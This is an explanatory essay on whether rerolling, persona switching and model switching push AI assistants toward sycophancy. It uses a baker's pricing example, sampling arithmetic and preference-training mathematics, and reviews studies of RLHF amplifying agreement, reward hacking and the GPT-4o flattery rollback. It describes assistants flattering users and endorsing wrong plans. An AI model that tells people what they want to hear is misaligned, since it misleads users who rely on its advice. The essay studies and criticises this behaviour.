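# Whether rerolls, persona switching and model switching weaken an AI assistant's ability to disagree

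## Rerolls, personas and model switching, and what honest disagreement means

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika, give people several ways to replace an answer they don't like. A *reroll* is a request for a new response to the same message; depending on the app, the user presses "retry" or "regenerate", or swipes. A *persona* is a character or tone that shapes how the assistant answers, and the user either picks it from a menu or writes it. *Model switching* means moving a question, or a whole subscription, from one AI model to another. People use these controls for many harmless reasons, such as wanting a shorter answer or a better poem, but they can also use them to discard an answer that was correct but unwelcome. If enough users do that, companies that learn from user behaviour may end up building assistants that disagree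 less.

A baker sells 1,000 loaves a month at £5. Each loaf costs her £3.50 to make, so she earns £1,500. She tells an assistant that she will cut the price to £4, expects to sell 50% more loaves, and will therefore make more profit. The assistant replies that her profit will fall, because 1,500 loaves at 50p profit each would earn her £750, and she would have to sell 3,000 to earn £1,500 again. She presses retry and gets a slightly softer answer with the same arithmetic. She sets a warmer persona, asks again, and gets much the same result. Then she pastes the question into a different model, gets a reply congratulating her on a bold move, and stops asking.

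Her retry sent the same model the same *context*, which is the text made up of the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far and her message. The warmer persona changed the instructions in the context but not the model. Going elsewhere gave her a different model, with different training and probably different standing instructions.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In SillyTavern, a chat interface for language models, users can click on a word in a reply to see the alternatives and their probabilities. If they choose an alternative, the reply regenerates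 from that point.

Small differences early in a response can change the rest of it a lot, because every later token depends on the ones before it. Suppose the reply to the baker opens with "The" seven times in ten and with "Great" once or twice. "The" can easily lead to "The problem is your margin". "Great idea" makes more praise more likely and an explanation of why the plan loses money less likely. Models that reason at length before they answer sample that reasoning too, so responses can diverge before the user sees any text.

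The *agreement probability*, or *p*, is the chance that one sampled response endorses a mistaken claim the user has made. If one reply in five would endorse the price cut, *p* is 0.2. A reroll samples again at the same *p*, so it doesn't make the model more agreeable, but a user who keeps rerolling will eventually get a reply that agrees unless *p* is very close to zero. Switching the persona or model can raise or lower *p*.

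Rerolls vary more when the model spreads its probabilities more widely. Developers can narrow the spread by lowering a setting called temperature, and training can narrow it too. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that in spring 2026 users of Character.AI's Pipsqueak 2 model complained that swipes, the app's version of rerolls, produced nearly identical replies. This is a defect for someone who wants a livelier story. For the baker, it would mean that retrying rarely changes the answer. That would be good for her if the answer was right, but she would be just as unlikely to get a different answer from a model that endorsed the price cut every time.

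Rerolling is also different from arguing. If the baker had typed "You're wrong, my customers are very loyal", the model would have generated its next reply from a context containing both its first answer and her objection. Her objection would put pressure on the model to give in, since that is one natural continuation of such an exchange, and it might also add useful information. A plain reroll does neither, because the context for the second answer doesn't include the first answer or any sign of her displeasure. Experiments in which models give in to users who push back are therefore weak evidence about rerolls.

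### The controls on offer in late 2026

ChatGPT places a retry icon under its responses. According to OpenAI's June 2026 help page, *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, users can retry any response in a conversation or branch into a new chat from an earlier point. According to Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*, Gemini users can regenerate only the most recent response, and they get arrows for moving between the versions. Some ChatGPT users say they can no longer move between versions. On OpenAI's forum, ZhurinovBeket wrote in *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?* that the earlier answer disappears after a retry, and a Pro subscriber made the same complaint in *Restore previous-version toggles after Retry / Try again in ChatGPT Web*. It is unclear how many users this affects, but it matters because a baker who can switch between a reply with the arithmetic and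 a reply without it at least sees that the two conflict.

Swiping is so much a part of using Character.AI that limiting it caused a backlash. PiunikaWeb reported in March 2026 that free users who ran out of daily swipes saw an offer of more swipes for Charms and an advertisement for unlimited swipes on the paid plan.

For personas, OpenAI offers a default style plus Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical, and the choice applies to all of a user's chats, including old ones. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes separate settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Fidji Simo, writing as OpenAI's applications chief in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, said the company offered these options because one default could not meet everyone's needs. Anthropic announced in *Styles are moving to skills* that it would remove Claude's styles menu and most of the default styles.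 Users can still write their own persona by defining roles or perspectives for Claude in a project's instructions, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features*. Under the older system, documented in Anthropic's *Configure and use styles*, the current style also applied to retries, so a user could reroll an answer in a different persona.

In companion apps, the persona is part of the relationship. Replika lets users choose a friend, a romantic partner, a sibling or a mentor, and each choice sets the tone of the chats. It also sells traits such as "Sassy" for coins or gems. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, notes that the company markets the product as "Always on your side". A good mentor or sibling can be on someone's side and still tell them they are making a mistake, but the slogan does little to lead users to expect that.

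Paying ChatGPT users can select GPT-6 or the older GPT-5.6 Sol and use a slider to set how long the model thinks, while free users get a smaller model called Luna, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Most slider levels run GPT-6 Sol, but the "Pro" level runs GPT-6 Astra, so asking for more thinking can also switch the model. Character.AI users pick a model in the chat menu. In April 2025, GitHub combined rerolling with model switching in Copilot, its assistant for programmers. The retry button runs the same prompt and context through another model and lets the user compare the outputs, according to GitHub's *Reload responses with other Copilot models on github.com* (2025).

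Users don't choose every change of model. Claude users can switch models mid-conversation, but Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* also describes automatic, labeled switches when safety filters block a request. Character.AI retired several models in April 2026 and moved existing chats to the newest one, and 404 Media found the company's users almost uniformly upset. Anyone counting switches as evidence of what users prefer has to exclude these cases.

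Retirements also push people to compare models deliberately. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* advises users to find the best replacement by testing models side by side on the conversations that matter most to them. This is sensible advice, but whether it favours candid models depends on how users judge the replacements.

### Tone, substance and warranted disagreement

*Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Nathan Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, similarly defines it as over-agreement or flattery "even when it reduces truthfulness". *Warranted disagreement* is a correction or challenge that the evidence supports. This excludes contradiction for its own sake, since an assistant that objected to every plan would be no more honest than one that praised them all.

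Agreement can be correct. If the baker's loaves cost £1.50 each to make, she earns £3,500 now and would earn £3,750 after the cut, provided her sales forecast holds, so "Yes, that should raise your profit" is the right answer. If they cost £3.50 each, the same answer is false. The model may be sycophantic, or it may have miscalculated. One way to find out is to present the plan as a stranger's, with no hint of what the user hopes to hear, and see whether the verdict changes. Counting how often an assistant agrees can't distinguish these cases without an independent check on who was right.

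Tone is a separate matter. "This loses money; you'd need to sell 3,000 loaves to earn what you earn now" is blunt. "I can see why a lower price appeals, and it may well bring in new customers, but you'd need to sell 3,000 loaves to earn what you earn now" is kind. Both have the same substance, so a baker who prefers the kind version loses no information. "Your customers will love it" leaves the substance out. A reply can also fall between these, keeping the arithmetic but surrounding it with so much encouragement that she thinks she has approval.

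OpenAI treats personality as a matter of tone, saying that it "only guides how ChatGPT communicates". The company's published sample answers mostly fit this description. For example, all seven styles confirm that ants farm fungi. But when asked whether one could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket, Efficient opens with "Possible but limited" and Candid with "not really", and a hurried reader would take away two different verdicts. OpenAI also promises that Candid will give "clear callouts of risks, gaps, and trade-offs", and a list of risks is surely content. None of the sample questions contains a mistaken claim, so the examples don't show whether Friendly would tell the baker about her margin.

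### How models learn from preferences

In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it to imitate example responses written by people or other models. If the examples include polite corrections of bad plans, the model learns to produce such corrections.

*Preference training* usually comes next. It uses *preference pairs*, each consisting of two responses to the same message and a record of which one somebody preferred. Developers like this data because, as Lambert explains, people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

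In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the pairs to train a *reward model*, which scores responses. In the standard version, the gap between two scores gives the predicted probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response. Equal scores mean 50%, and a gap of two points means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The assistant then generates many responses, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs, raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. Both methods make the assistant more likely to produce the kinds of responses that were preferred in the pairs.

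Lambert points out that the preferred response in a pair is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. The pair on its own also doesn't include the reason for the choice. If the baker's choice of the congratulation over the arithmetic became a pair, it would count in favor of the warmer tone, the shorter text and the false conclusion all at once. Developers would need many other pairs to separate the three.

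It also matters who chooses between responses. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models. Apps also collect judgements from ordinary users through thumbs-up buttons and side-by-side comparisons, and whether companies train on these or only use them to evaluate models varies by app. Image generators such as Midjourney do train on which picture a user selects. Lambert also raises an open question, which he traces to the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the responses, given the risk of sycophancy. A company can have different paid annotators write prompts and judge responses, but a user who rerolls always does both.

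### What one user loses, and what later models learn

The question about selection has two parts, and one concerns only the baker. The *kept response* is the one a user continues from after one or more rerolls. If users tend to discard responses because those responses challenge them, and the next draw, persona or model is more likely to agree, their kept responses will be worse advice than the ones they discarded. Acting on the response that congratulates her would cost the baker £750 a month. But she has read the arithmetic more than once by then, and she may remember it when she next does her accounts.

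The other part concerns everyone who uses a later model. A reroll is *implicit feedback*, meaning approval or disapproval that a company infers from behaviour. If the company logs the discarded response as rejected and the kept one as preferred, it can end up with a preference pair that ranks the wrong sum above the right one. User feedback can go wrong in roughly this way, as OpenAI learned when it withdrew an overly flattering update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. Switching can have an effect even without training data, because a cancelled subscription reduces revenue.

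Either harm can occur without the other. The baker can talk herself into a bad decision on an app that never trains on her chats. A million users could reroll for a warmer tone without becoming any worse informed, and their logs could still shift what the next model learns if the warmer replies also happened to be the ones that agreed.

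## The case that user selection wears disagreement down

User selection could make assistants more agreeable even if no company set out to build a flatterer. The argument has four premises, and each only has to hold on average:

1. People reroll more often after a response that challenges them than after one that agrees with them.
2. A new sample sometimes takes a different stance from the response it replaces.
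3. The company records the kept response as preferred to the discarded one.
4. The company uses that record to train models or to decide which model to release.

The first two premises are enough to harm one user, but the effect on later models needs all four.

The same argument applies, with small changes, to switching personas or models. People leave a candid model more often than an agreeable one, the replacement agrees with them more, and the company treats the switch as a judgment of quality. The switch is recorded in usage or subscription figures rather than as a preference pair.

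### Who makes the argument

The clearest statement about rerolls is in a blog post, tianpan.co's *The Reroll Button as a Product Decision*. It describes a user who rerolls an unwelcome answer and gives the second one a thumbs-up. The company's logs keep the first answer but not the reason the user discarded it. The post concludes that a company has "built a sycophancy pump" if it treats rerolling one answer and keeping the next as a preference.

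The mechanism makes sense, but the post gives no source for its usage figures, such as a median power user who rerolls 2.4 times per response. It also overstates OpenAI's explanation of the failed GPT-4o update by claiming that OpenAI named "this exact dynamic". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the failure partly to a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and acknowledges that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", but it doesn't mention rerolls.

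Academic versions of the argument also concern ratings. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people who had discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again, although it had made them less willing to apologise. They see "perverse incentives for sycophancy to persist" and warn of a feedback loop between engagement metrics and training. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports similar views among some ChatGPT users. Many blamed a business decision to keep people engaged, while some thought users had collectively shaped the behaviour.

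### Why the first and third premises are plausible

Vanity is the obvious reason to reroll an answer that disagrees with the user, but surprise alone can also prompt it. A baker who expects to hear that her price cut will work may retry an answer that says it won't, just to see whether it was a fluke. She has much less reason to retry an answer she expected.

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows that checking surprising answers more often can reward sycophancy even if nobody enjoys agreement. In its mathematical model, a company advertises a certain reliability, its AI is less reliable than that on the user's topic, and the company wants to hide the difference. A reliable source can depart further from what the user already believes, so the company has a reason to make a weaker AI exaggerate how far its answers depart from that belief. If users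 check all answers at the same rate, the company's best policy is to exaggerate, which is the opposite of sycophancy. But if they check surprising answers sufficiently more often, every optimal policy shifts at least some answers towards what the user believes, because users check those answers less.

The result doesn't transfer directly to rerolls, because a check in this model reveals the truth, while a reroll only produces another sample. It does suggest that asymmetric scrutiny, which is roughly what the first premise describes, can be harmful even when users are sincerely trying to catch errors.

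The third premise also has a reasonable basis. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which tries to improve an assistant's answers by learning from a user's past chats, assumes that people intervene to get a response they will like better, and that on average they succeed. The assumption covers follow-up messages that contain feedback, which often give the user's reason. A reroll gives no reason, but the assumption is probably true of many rerolls too.

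An accurate answer can leave a user dissatisfied. *The Thumbs-Down on the Right Answer*, from tianpan.co, gives the example of an assistant that correctly tells a user they owe $4,200 in tax and gets a thumbs-down. The rating accurately reflects how the user felt, but a company that trains on it as a measure of quality will teach its model to avoid correct answers that users dislike.

### What one user gets by trying again

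Suppose each response independently has probability *p* of endorsing the baker's mistaken plan. The chance that all *N* responses, including the first, challenge her is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one endorses the plan is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

| Agreement probability (*p*) | 1 try | 3 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

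A determined user can get agreement from a model that usually challenges her. She needs five tries on average if the chance of agreement on each try is 20%, and a hundred if it is 1%, though most people would give up long before that.

The formula applies to one prompt with one *p*, and using an average across prompts can give a badly wrong result. If a fifth of prompts always get agreement and the rest never do, the average is 20%, but rerolling never changes the stance on any prompt. If half the prompts have a *p* of 40% and the other half have a *p* of zero, the average is also 20%, but ten tries produce agreement on about 50% of prompts, not the 89% the formula gives. To measure how much rerolling matters, a researcher has to sample the same prompt repeatedly.

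Switching models gets around a low *p* in fewer tries than rerolling. If one model endorses the plan 1% of the time, a second 20% and a third 60%, asking each of them once gives a 68% chance of at least one endorsement. Asking the first model ten times gives a 10% chance. Switching personas works the same way if it changes *p*. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised, among other fixes, personalisation features that would give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. More control may well be good for users, but it also gives them more ways to find an assistant that agrees.

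There is some evidence that people who can choose between AIs favor one that agrees with them. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

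### What the agreeing answer is worth

Rerolling also makes the eventual agreement less informative. Suppose the assistant endorses good plans 90% of the time and bad plans 20% of the time, and the baker initially thinks her plan has a 50% chance of being good. If the first response agrees, she should raise that to 82%. But if she is willing to draw up to ten responses and looks only for one that agrees, she will almost always find one for a good plan and will find one 89% of the time for a bad plan, so finding one should raise her confidence only to 53%.

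She could judge the plan more accurately by also counting the answers she discarded. With the same numbers and independent draws, three challenges followed by one endorsement should leave her more than 99% sure that the plan is bad. The harm to one user therefore comes mainly from forgetting or discounting the earlier answers, which is easier to do when the interface hides them.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) calls sycophancy "a bias in the selection of the data people see". In its experiment, people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers from examples an AI gave them. Examples that fitted their guesses could make them very confident on little evidence, even though every example was valid. The AI selected those examples, but a user who rerolls until she gets agreement selects the answers herself, and she may do so with an assistant that is honest four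 times out of five.

### From discarded answers to a more agreeable model

Rerolls can affect training much more than they affect the people who reroll. Suppose users reroll half of the responses that challenge them and a tenth of those that agree with them, nobody rerolls twice, and the company counts the second response as preferred. These rates are hypothetical.

At *p* = 0.2, a thousand messages containing the mistaken claim get 800 challenges and 200 agreements. Users reroll 400 of the challenges, and 80 of the new responses agree. They reroll 20 of the agreements, and 16 of the new responses challenge them. The company now has 96 *mixed pairs*, each with one agreeing and one challenging response. The agreeing response wins in 80 of them and the challenging response in 16, a ratio of 5 to 1. The other 324 pairs don't show which stance users prefer, because both responses take the same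 one.

The ratio doesn't depend on *p*. A challenge followed by an agreement has probability (1 − *p*) × 0.5 × *p*, and an agreement followed by a challenge has probability *p* × 0.1 × (1 − *p*). The *p*(1 − *p*) cancels, which leaves 0.5 divided by 0.1, or 5. A more honest model produces fewer mixed pairs, but those pairs are skewed toward agreement just as strongly.

The standard reward model, the Bradley-Terry model, sets the gap between two responses' scores equal to the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. If those odds are 5 to 1 in favour of agreement, the agreeing response scores ln 5, or about 1.61, higher. An idealised version of preference training then multiplies each response's probability by e^(β*r*) and rescales the results so that they sum to one, where *r* is the response's reward and β is the *optimisation strength*, which determines how far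 training moves the model towards high rewards.

At a strength of 1, the odds of agreement rise fivefold. This raises a model's agreement rate from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 56% (5 to 4), or from 1% (1 to 99) to about 5% (5 to 99).

| Agreement before training | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 56% | 86% |
| 5% | 11% | 21% | 57% |
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 20% |

At first, the users whose clicks produced the training data barely notice a difference, because 264 of the thousand responses they ended up with agree, or 26%, compared with 20% before any rerolling. Training at strength 1 produces 56% agreement because the preference pairs leave out everyone who kept their first answer, including the 400 people who accepted a challenge. If the company instead used supervised fine-tuning to imitate all the kept responses, the target would be 26%.

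The new model would also look better on a dashboard because, under the same assumptions, users reroll 28% of its responses to mistaken claims, compared with 42% of the old model's. A product team could easily conclude, as tianpan.co warns, that "the model got smarter". A company that never trained on rerolls could get a similar result by testing several candidate models and releasing the one with the lowest reroll rate.

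The calculation makes an important assumption in the argument's favour, that rerolls are the only source of mixed pairs. If professional annotators supply the other pairs and prefer the correction 2 to 1, the reward model scores agreement higher only when reroll pairs make up more than a third of all mixed pairs. If reroll pairs make up a tenth, training reduces agreement from 20% to about 13%. OpenAI described a similar balance in its account of the GPT-4o failure. Its primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check, and the company believes that the update's combined changes weakened that signal's influence.

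### When optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They study human raters and don't discuss rerolls, but their mathematics applies to any process that turns choices between responses into a reward.

The analysis starts from a base model, meaning the model before preference training, and a prompt that conveys a false belief. Each response scores 1 if it endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. The first theorem shows that idealised preference training changes agreement by exactly the covariance between this score and the weight e^(β*r*), divided by the average weight, with both computed over the base model's responses. Agreement therefore increases if the base model's agreeing responses carry a higher average weight than its corrections, and decreases if they carry a lower one.

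With only two kinds of response, the change in agreement becomes

*p*(1 − *p*) × (average weight of agreements − average weight of challenges) ÷ average weight of all responses.

The worked example gives agreement a weight of 5 and a challenge a weight of 1. At *p* = 0.2, the change is 0.16 × 4 ÷ 1.8, or about 36 percentage points. At *p* = 0.01, it is 0.0099 × 4 ÷ 1.04, or about 4 points.

Because of the factor *p*(1 − *p*), training hardly changes a model that is confident in the truth. This training makes some of the model's existing responses more common and others rarer, so if the model almost never endorses the baker's plan, there are very few endorsements to reinforce. Confident errors also change little, because a model that endorses the plan 99% of the time rarely produces a correction to reinforce.

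This protection has limits. It depends on the model remaining confident after the user states her view, and a model that gets the sum right when asked neutrally may become less confident once the baker says what she hopes to hear. An increase from 1% to 5%, though small for one user, also means that nearly five times as many people get bad advice from a product with a billion users. And a strong enough push overcomes the protection, as the 20% in the bottom right of the table shows.

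Whether preference training raises or lowers agreement can depend on how strongly a company optimises. Shapira and colleagues show that when optimisation is weak, only average rewards matter, so agreement rises if it earns more on average. A few outstanding responses can dominate when optimisation is strong. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Agreement has the higher average, so at an optimisation strength of 0.5 it rises from 20% to 23%. At a strength of 2 it falls to 4%, because the excellent corrections are weighted so heavily. A model that can disagree unusually well may therefore come out of preference training more honest, even if raters dislike its ordinary corrections.

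### Rerolling as best-of-N selection

In *best-of-N selection*, software draws *N* responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. A user who rerolls selects in a similar way, using her own reaction as the reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that best-of-*N* selection increases agreement by *N* times the covariance between agreement and *U*ᴺ⁻¹, where *U* is the response's reward quantile, the share of the model's responses that score no higher than it does.

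The formula for one user is a special case of this theorem. The theorem also says that the chosen response agrees with probability *N* times the average of *U*ᴺ⁻¹, counting challenges as zero in the average. Suppose a user ranks every agreeing response above every challenge. Agreeing responses then fill the top *p* of the ranking, so their quantiles are spread evenly from 1 − *p* to 1. Integrating *N* × *u*ᴺ⁻¹ over that range gives 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which means she gets agreement unless all *N* responses challenge her. The probability is the same if she stops at the first agreeing response instead of drawing all *N*.

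The theorem also applies to a user with the opposite taste. If she ranks every challenge above every agreement, she ends up with agreement only when all *N* responses agree, which happens 0.8% of the time at *p* = 0.2 and three tries. Rerolling itself favors neither agreement nor disagreement, so the argument depends heavily on the first premise.

### How much bias raters need

A reward model can only learn to favour agreement from choices that favour it. Shapira and colleagues measure this bias by averaging, over a prompt's mixed pairs, the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response. If the reward model can fit the raters' preferences exactly, this average equals the gap in mean reward between agreement and correction. In the reroll example, both are ln 5. If the fit is imperfect, agreement is guaranteed a higher mean reward than correction only when the bias exceeds a margin that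 depends on the size of the errors.

Agreement can win most comparisons and still become less common under weak optimisation. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses are mild and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is gushing and loses 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but weak optimisation would reduce it because its average log-odds of winning are slightly negative. This could matter for rerolls, since users who like some encouragement may still be put off by an assistant that calls a doubtful price cut "genius".

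Bias in real preference data looks much milder than 5 to 1. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to score how far responses in three public datasets validated the user's claims. Most often, the preferred and rejected responses tied. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowdworkers' choices, the preferred response was more validating 35.5% of the time and less validating 24.9% of the time. In Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own questions, the figures were 28.4% and 19.8%. In Community Alignment, which sampled annotators from five countries, the two figures were almost equal.

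Excluding ties, the preference for validation in the first two datasets was about 1.4 to 1. Using that ratio in the same calculation at strength 1 would raise agreement from 20% to 26%, rather than to 56%. Much of the preference was also harmless, because it appeared where the user's claim was valid.

The exception was invalid claims about moral and interpersonal matters. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred response to these claims was more often the more validating one than the less validating one, by a margin of 23.4 percentage points. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment. People may be more tempted to seek a second opinion when they are wrong about a quarrel with their sister than when they are wrong about a capital city. But these figures come from raters choosing between two responses they were shown, and people who reroll may have stronger or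 different preferences.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias is greatest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because that person is especially likely to share the mistaken belief. This is the situation in every reroll. The Chatbot Arena result for moral claims fits the conjecture. However, the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions, and across all claims HH-RLHF shows a slightly larger preference for validation than Chatbot Arena. A proper test would have prompt writers and strangers judge the same pairs of responses.

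### What the experiments found

Shapira and colleagues tested whether existing reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think so but aren't sure. Other prompts contain a correct first answer followed by the user's objection, so they test arguing, not rerolling. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

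Agreeing responses earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for three reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, so larger size did not help. That share is worrying for questions with a known right answer, but corrective responses still earned the higher average reward on most prompts.

The researchers then tested whether these scores predicted the effects of optimisation. They applied best-of-N selection to a separate model that had received supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. As *N* grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on prompts where it favoured correction. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the fine-tuned version across the full set of prompts.

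The direction of the effect is therefore fairly well supported, but its cause is less certain. The supportive and accurate responses came from different instructions, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment, so the reward models may have favoured an encouraging style rather than agreement itself. The public reward models are also small, and companies often use larger, private ones.

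*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a newer reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2. Using it to select responses for further training reduced reward hacking, in which a model games its objective, but amplified sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that would stop optimisation from increasing it, though they haven't tested that penalty in training.

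### How small shifts could compound

A model's confidence limits how far one round of training can shift it. But if a company trains each model on users' choices among the previous model's responses, the shifts can build on one another.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a loop of this kind, motivated by image generators such as Midjourney, whose users' picks end up in later training data. At each round the model produces *K* samples, a user picks one with a probability that depends on its reward, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. The loop steadily shifts the model towards whatever users reward, even though it involves no reward model and the next model is not trained on the rejected samples. When *K* is very large, *t* rounds have the same effect as RLHF with an optimisation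 strength of *t*.

If the odds of agreement rose fivefold each round, the model that agrees 1% of the time would agree 5% of the time after one round, then 20%, then 56%. When users choose between only two samples, agreement rises much more slowly, because no response can more than double in frequency in a single round. If users still prefer agreement 5 to 1, agreement passes 50% in the ninth round instead of the third.

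The shift toward agreement would be easy to miss in the early rounds. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the gain in expected reward at each round is at least proportional to how much the rewards vary among the model's responses. When almost every response challenges the user, the rewards vary little and the model changes little. The shift speeds up as agreeing responses become more common, and slows again only when most responses agree. A company that checked its model after one round and found that agreement had risen by less than a percentage point might reasonably conclude that there was no problem.

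The loop is idealised. Ferbach and colleagues tested it on simple synthetic data and small images, not conversations, and it would apply to an assistant only if the company kept feeding user choices back into training without correcting for them. When the researchers mixed fixed reference data into every round, users' choices still raised the expected reward, but the model could drift only a limited distance from the reference data. For an assistant, that data could include examples of polite, accurate disagreement.

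## The case that these choices leave honesty intact or improve it

Assistants sometimes challenge people wrongly, and discarding the answer is then sensible, so a discarded challenge is not always a loss. Someone who picks a gentler persona may want the same facts in a kinder voice. Someone who asks three models may be checking an answer, and some people change their settings because they are tired of praise. Users may not be the original source of a model's tendency to agree, since the model could learn it before any preference training.

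### Rerolls can correct errors

Suppose an assistant challenges users 100 times, and 70 of the challenges are right and 30 are wrong. Users reroll 30% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. They discard 21 right challenges and 24 wrong ones, so more than half of the 45 discarded challenges were wrong. Of the 55 challenges they accept, 49 are right, or 89%. UPSHIFT assumes that people who intervene usually get a better response, which depends on users having some skill of this kind.

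Whether these users end up better informed depends on what replaces the discarded answers. If they reroll once and keep the result, and new responses are right as often as the original challenges were, they finish with 80.5 right answers on average instead of 70. If they reroll until the assistant agrees with them, they finish with 73, because they turn 24 bad challenges into correct agreement and 21 good challenges into false agreement.

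| Right challenges, out of 100 | Share of right ones rerolled | Share of wrong ones rerolled | Right answers after one reroll | Right answers after rerolling until the assistant agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30% | 80% | 80.5 | 73 |
| 90 | 30% | 80% | 94.5 | 71 |
| 70 | 37% | 43% | 71 | 57 |

In the second row, holding out for agreement does more damage when the assistant is more accurate, because more of the challenges that users discard are right. A single reroll doesn't have this problem, and it helps whenever users reroll wrong answers even slightly more often than right ones.

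The rates in the third row come from an experiment in *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024). People judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with the help of an AI's suggestion, and could press a button to see another person's opinion. The researchers hoped people would press it mainly when the AI was wrong. In one group, those who used the button at all pressed it on 37% of the reviews the AI got right and 43% of those it got wrong. In another group, the figures were 47% and 51%. The difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.086).

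Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found even less skill at deciding when to check a chatbot's answer. They gave 199 people six trivia questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly, and used a browser extension to log which pages people opened. Whether the chatbot was right did not predict whether participants questioned it further, opened another AI tool or visited an ordinary website. Most people had fixed habits, with 82 visiting ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots less checked other sources more often.

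Neither experiment measured rerolls or had the AI contradict something the participant had just said. People may also be better at spotting errors in their own affairs. If an assistant assumes that the baker's loaves cost £3.50 each to make when they cost £1.50, she will notice immediately. But feeling knowledgeable isn't enough to catch errors, since people in the trivia experiment who said they were familiar with a topic were less accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

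The argument is therefore strongest for mistakes that a user can recognise from the answer itself, such as a wrong cost or a misread question. It is much weaker when the user's only sign of a mistake is that she dislikes the conclusion. If the baker does spot a wrong cost, typing the right one will help her more than a reroll, which generates another answer from the same message.

### Choosing how an assistant speaks

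In its April 2025 statement apologising for flattery in the GPT-4o update, OpenAI argued that people should be able to adjust ChatGPT's behaviour where this was "safe and feasible". It planned to let them choose between several default personalities and give feedback that would change a conversation as it happened. It also promised to change its training and standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy.

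The appeal to choice has a long philosophical tradition behind it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force them to do something. Gerald Dworkin examined in *Paternalism* (1972) when such interference might be justified, for example because the person would consent to it in advance. If a company made everyone use a blunt persona for their own good, Mill's followers would have grounds to object.

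They would have much less reason to object to an assistant that tells the baker her plan loses money. Mill discusses a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If the danger is uncertain, he says, others should warn the man but not stop him, because only he can decide whether the crossing is worth the risk. Warranted disagreement is this kind of warning. The baker can still cut her price, and she knows more about what she is choosing. Respect for her autonomy therefore supports letting her choose the tone, but not leaving out the arithmetic without telling her.

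A manager who has made up her mind might want some encouragement before she tells her staff. If she asks for a persona that she knows will cheer for anything, its cheering doesn't deceive her, and refusing her request would be meddlesome. But she can't tell from a menu label such as "Friendly" whether she has chosen a kinder adviser or one that will approve of whatever she proposes.

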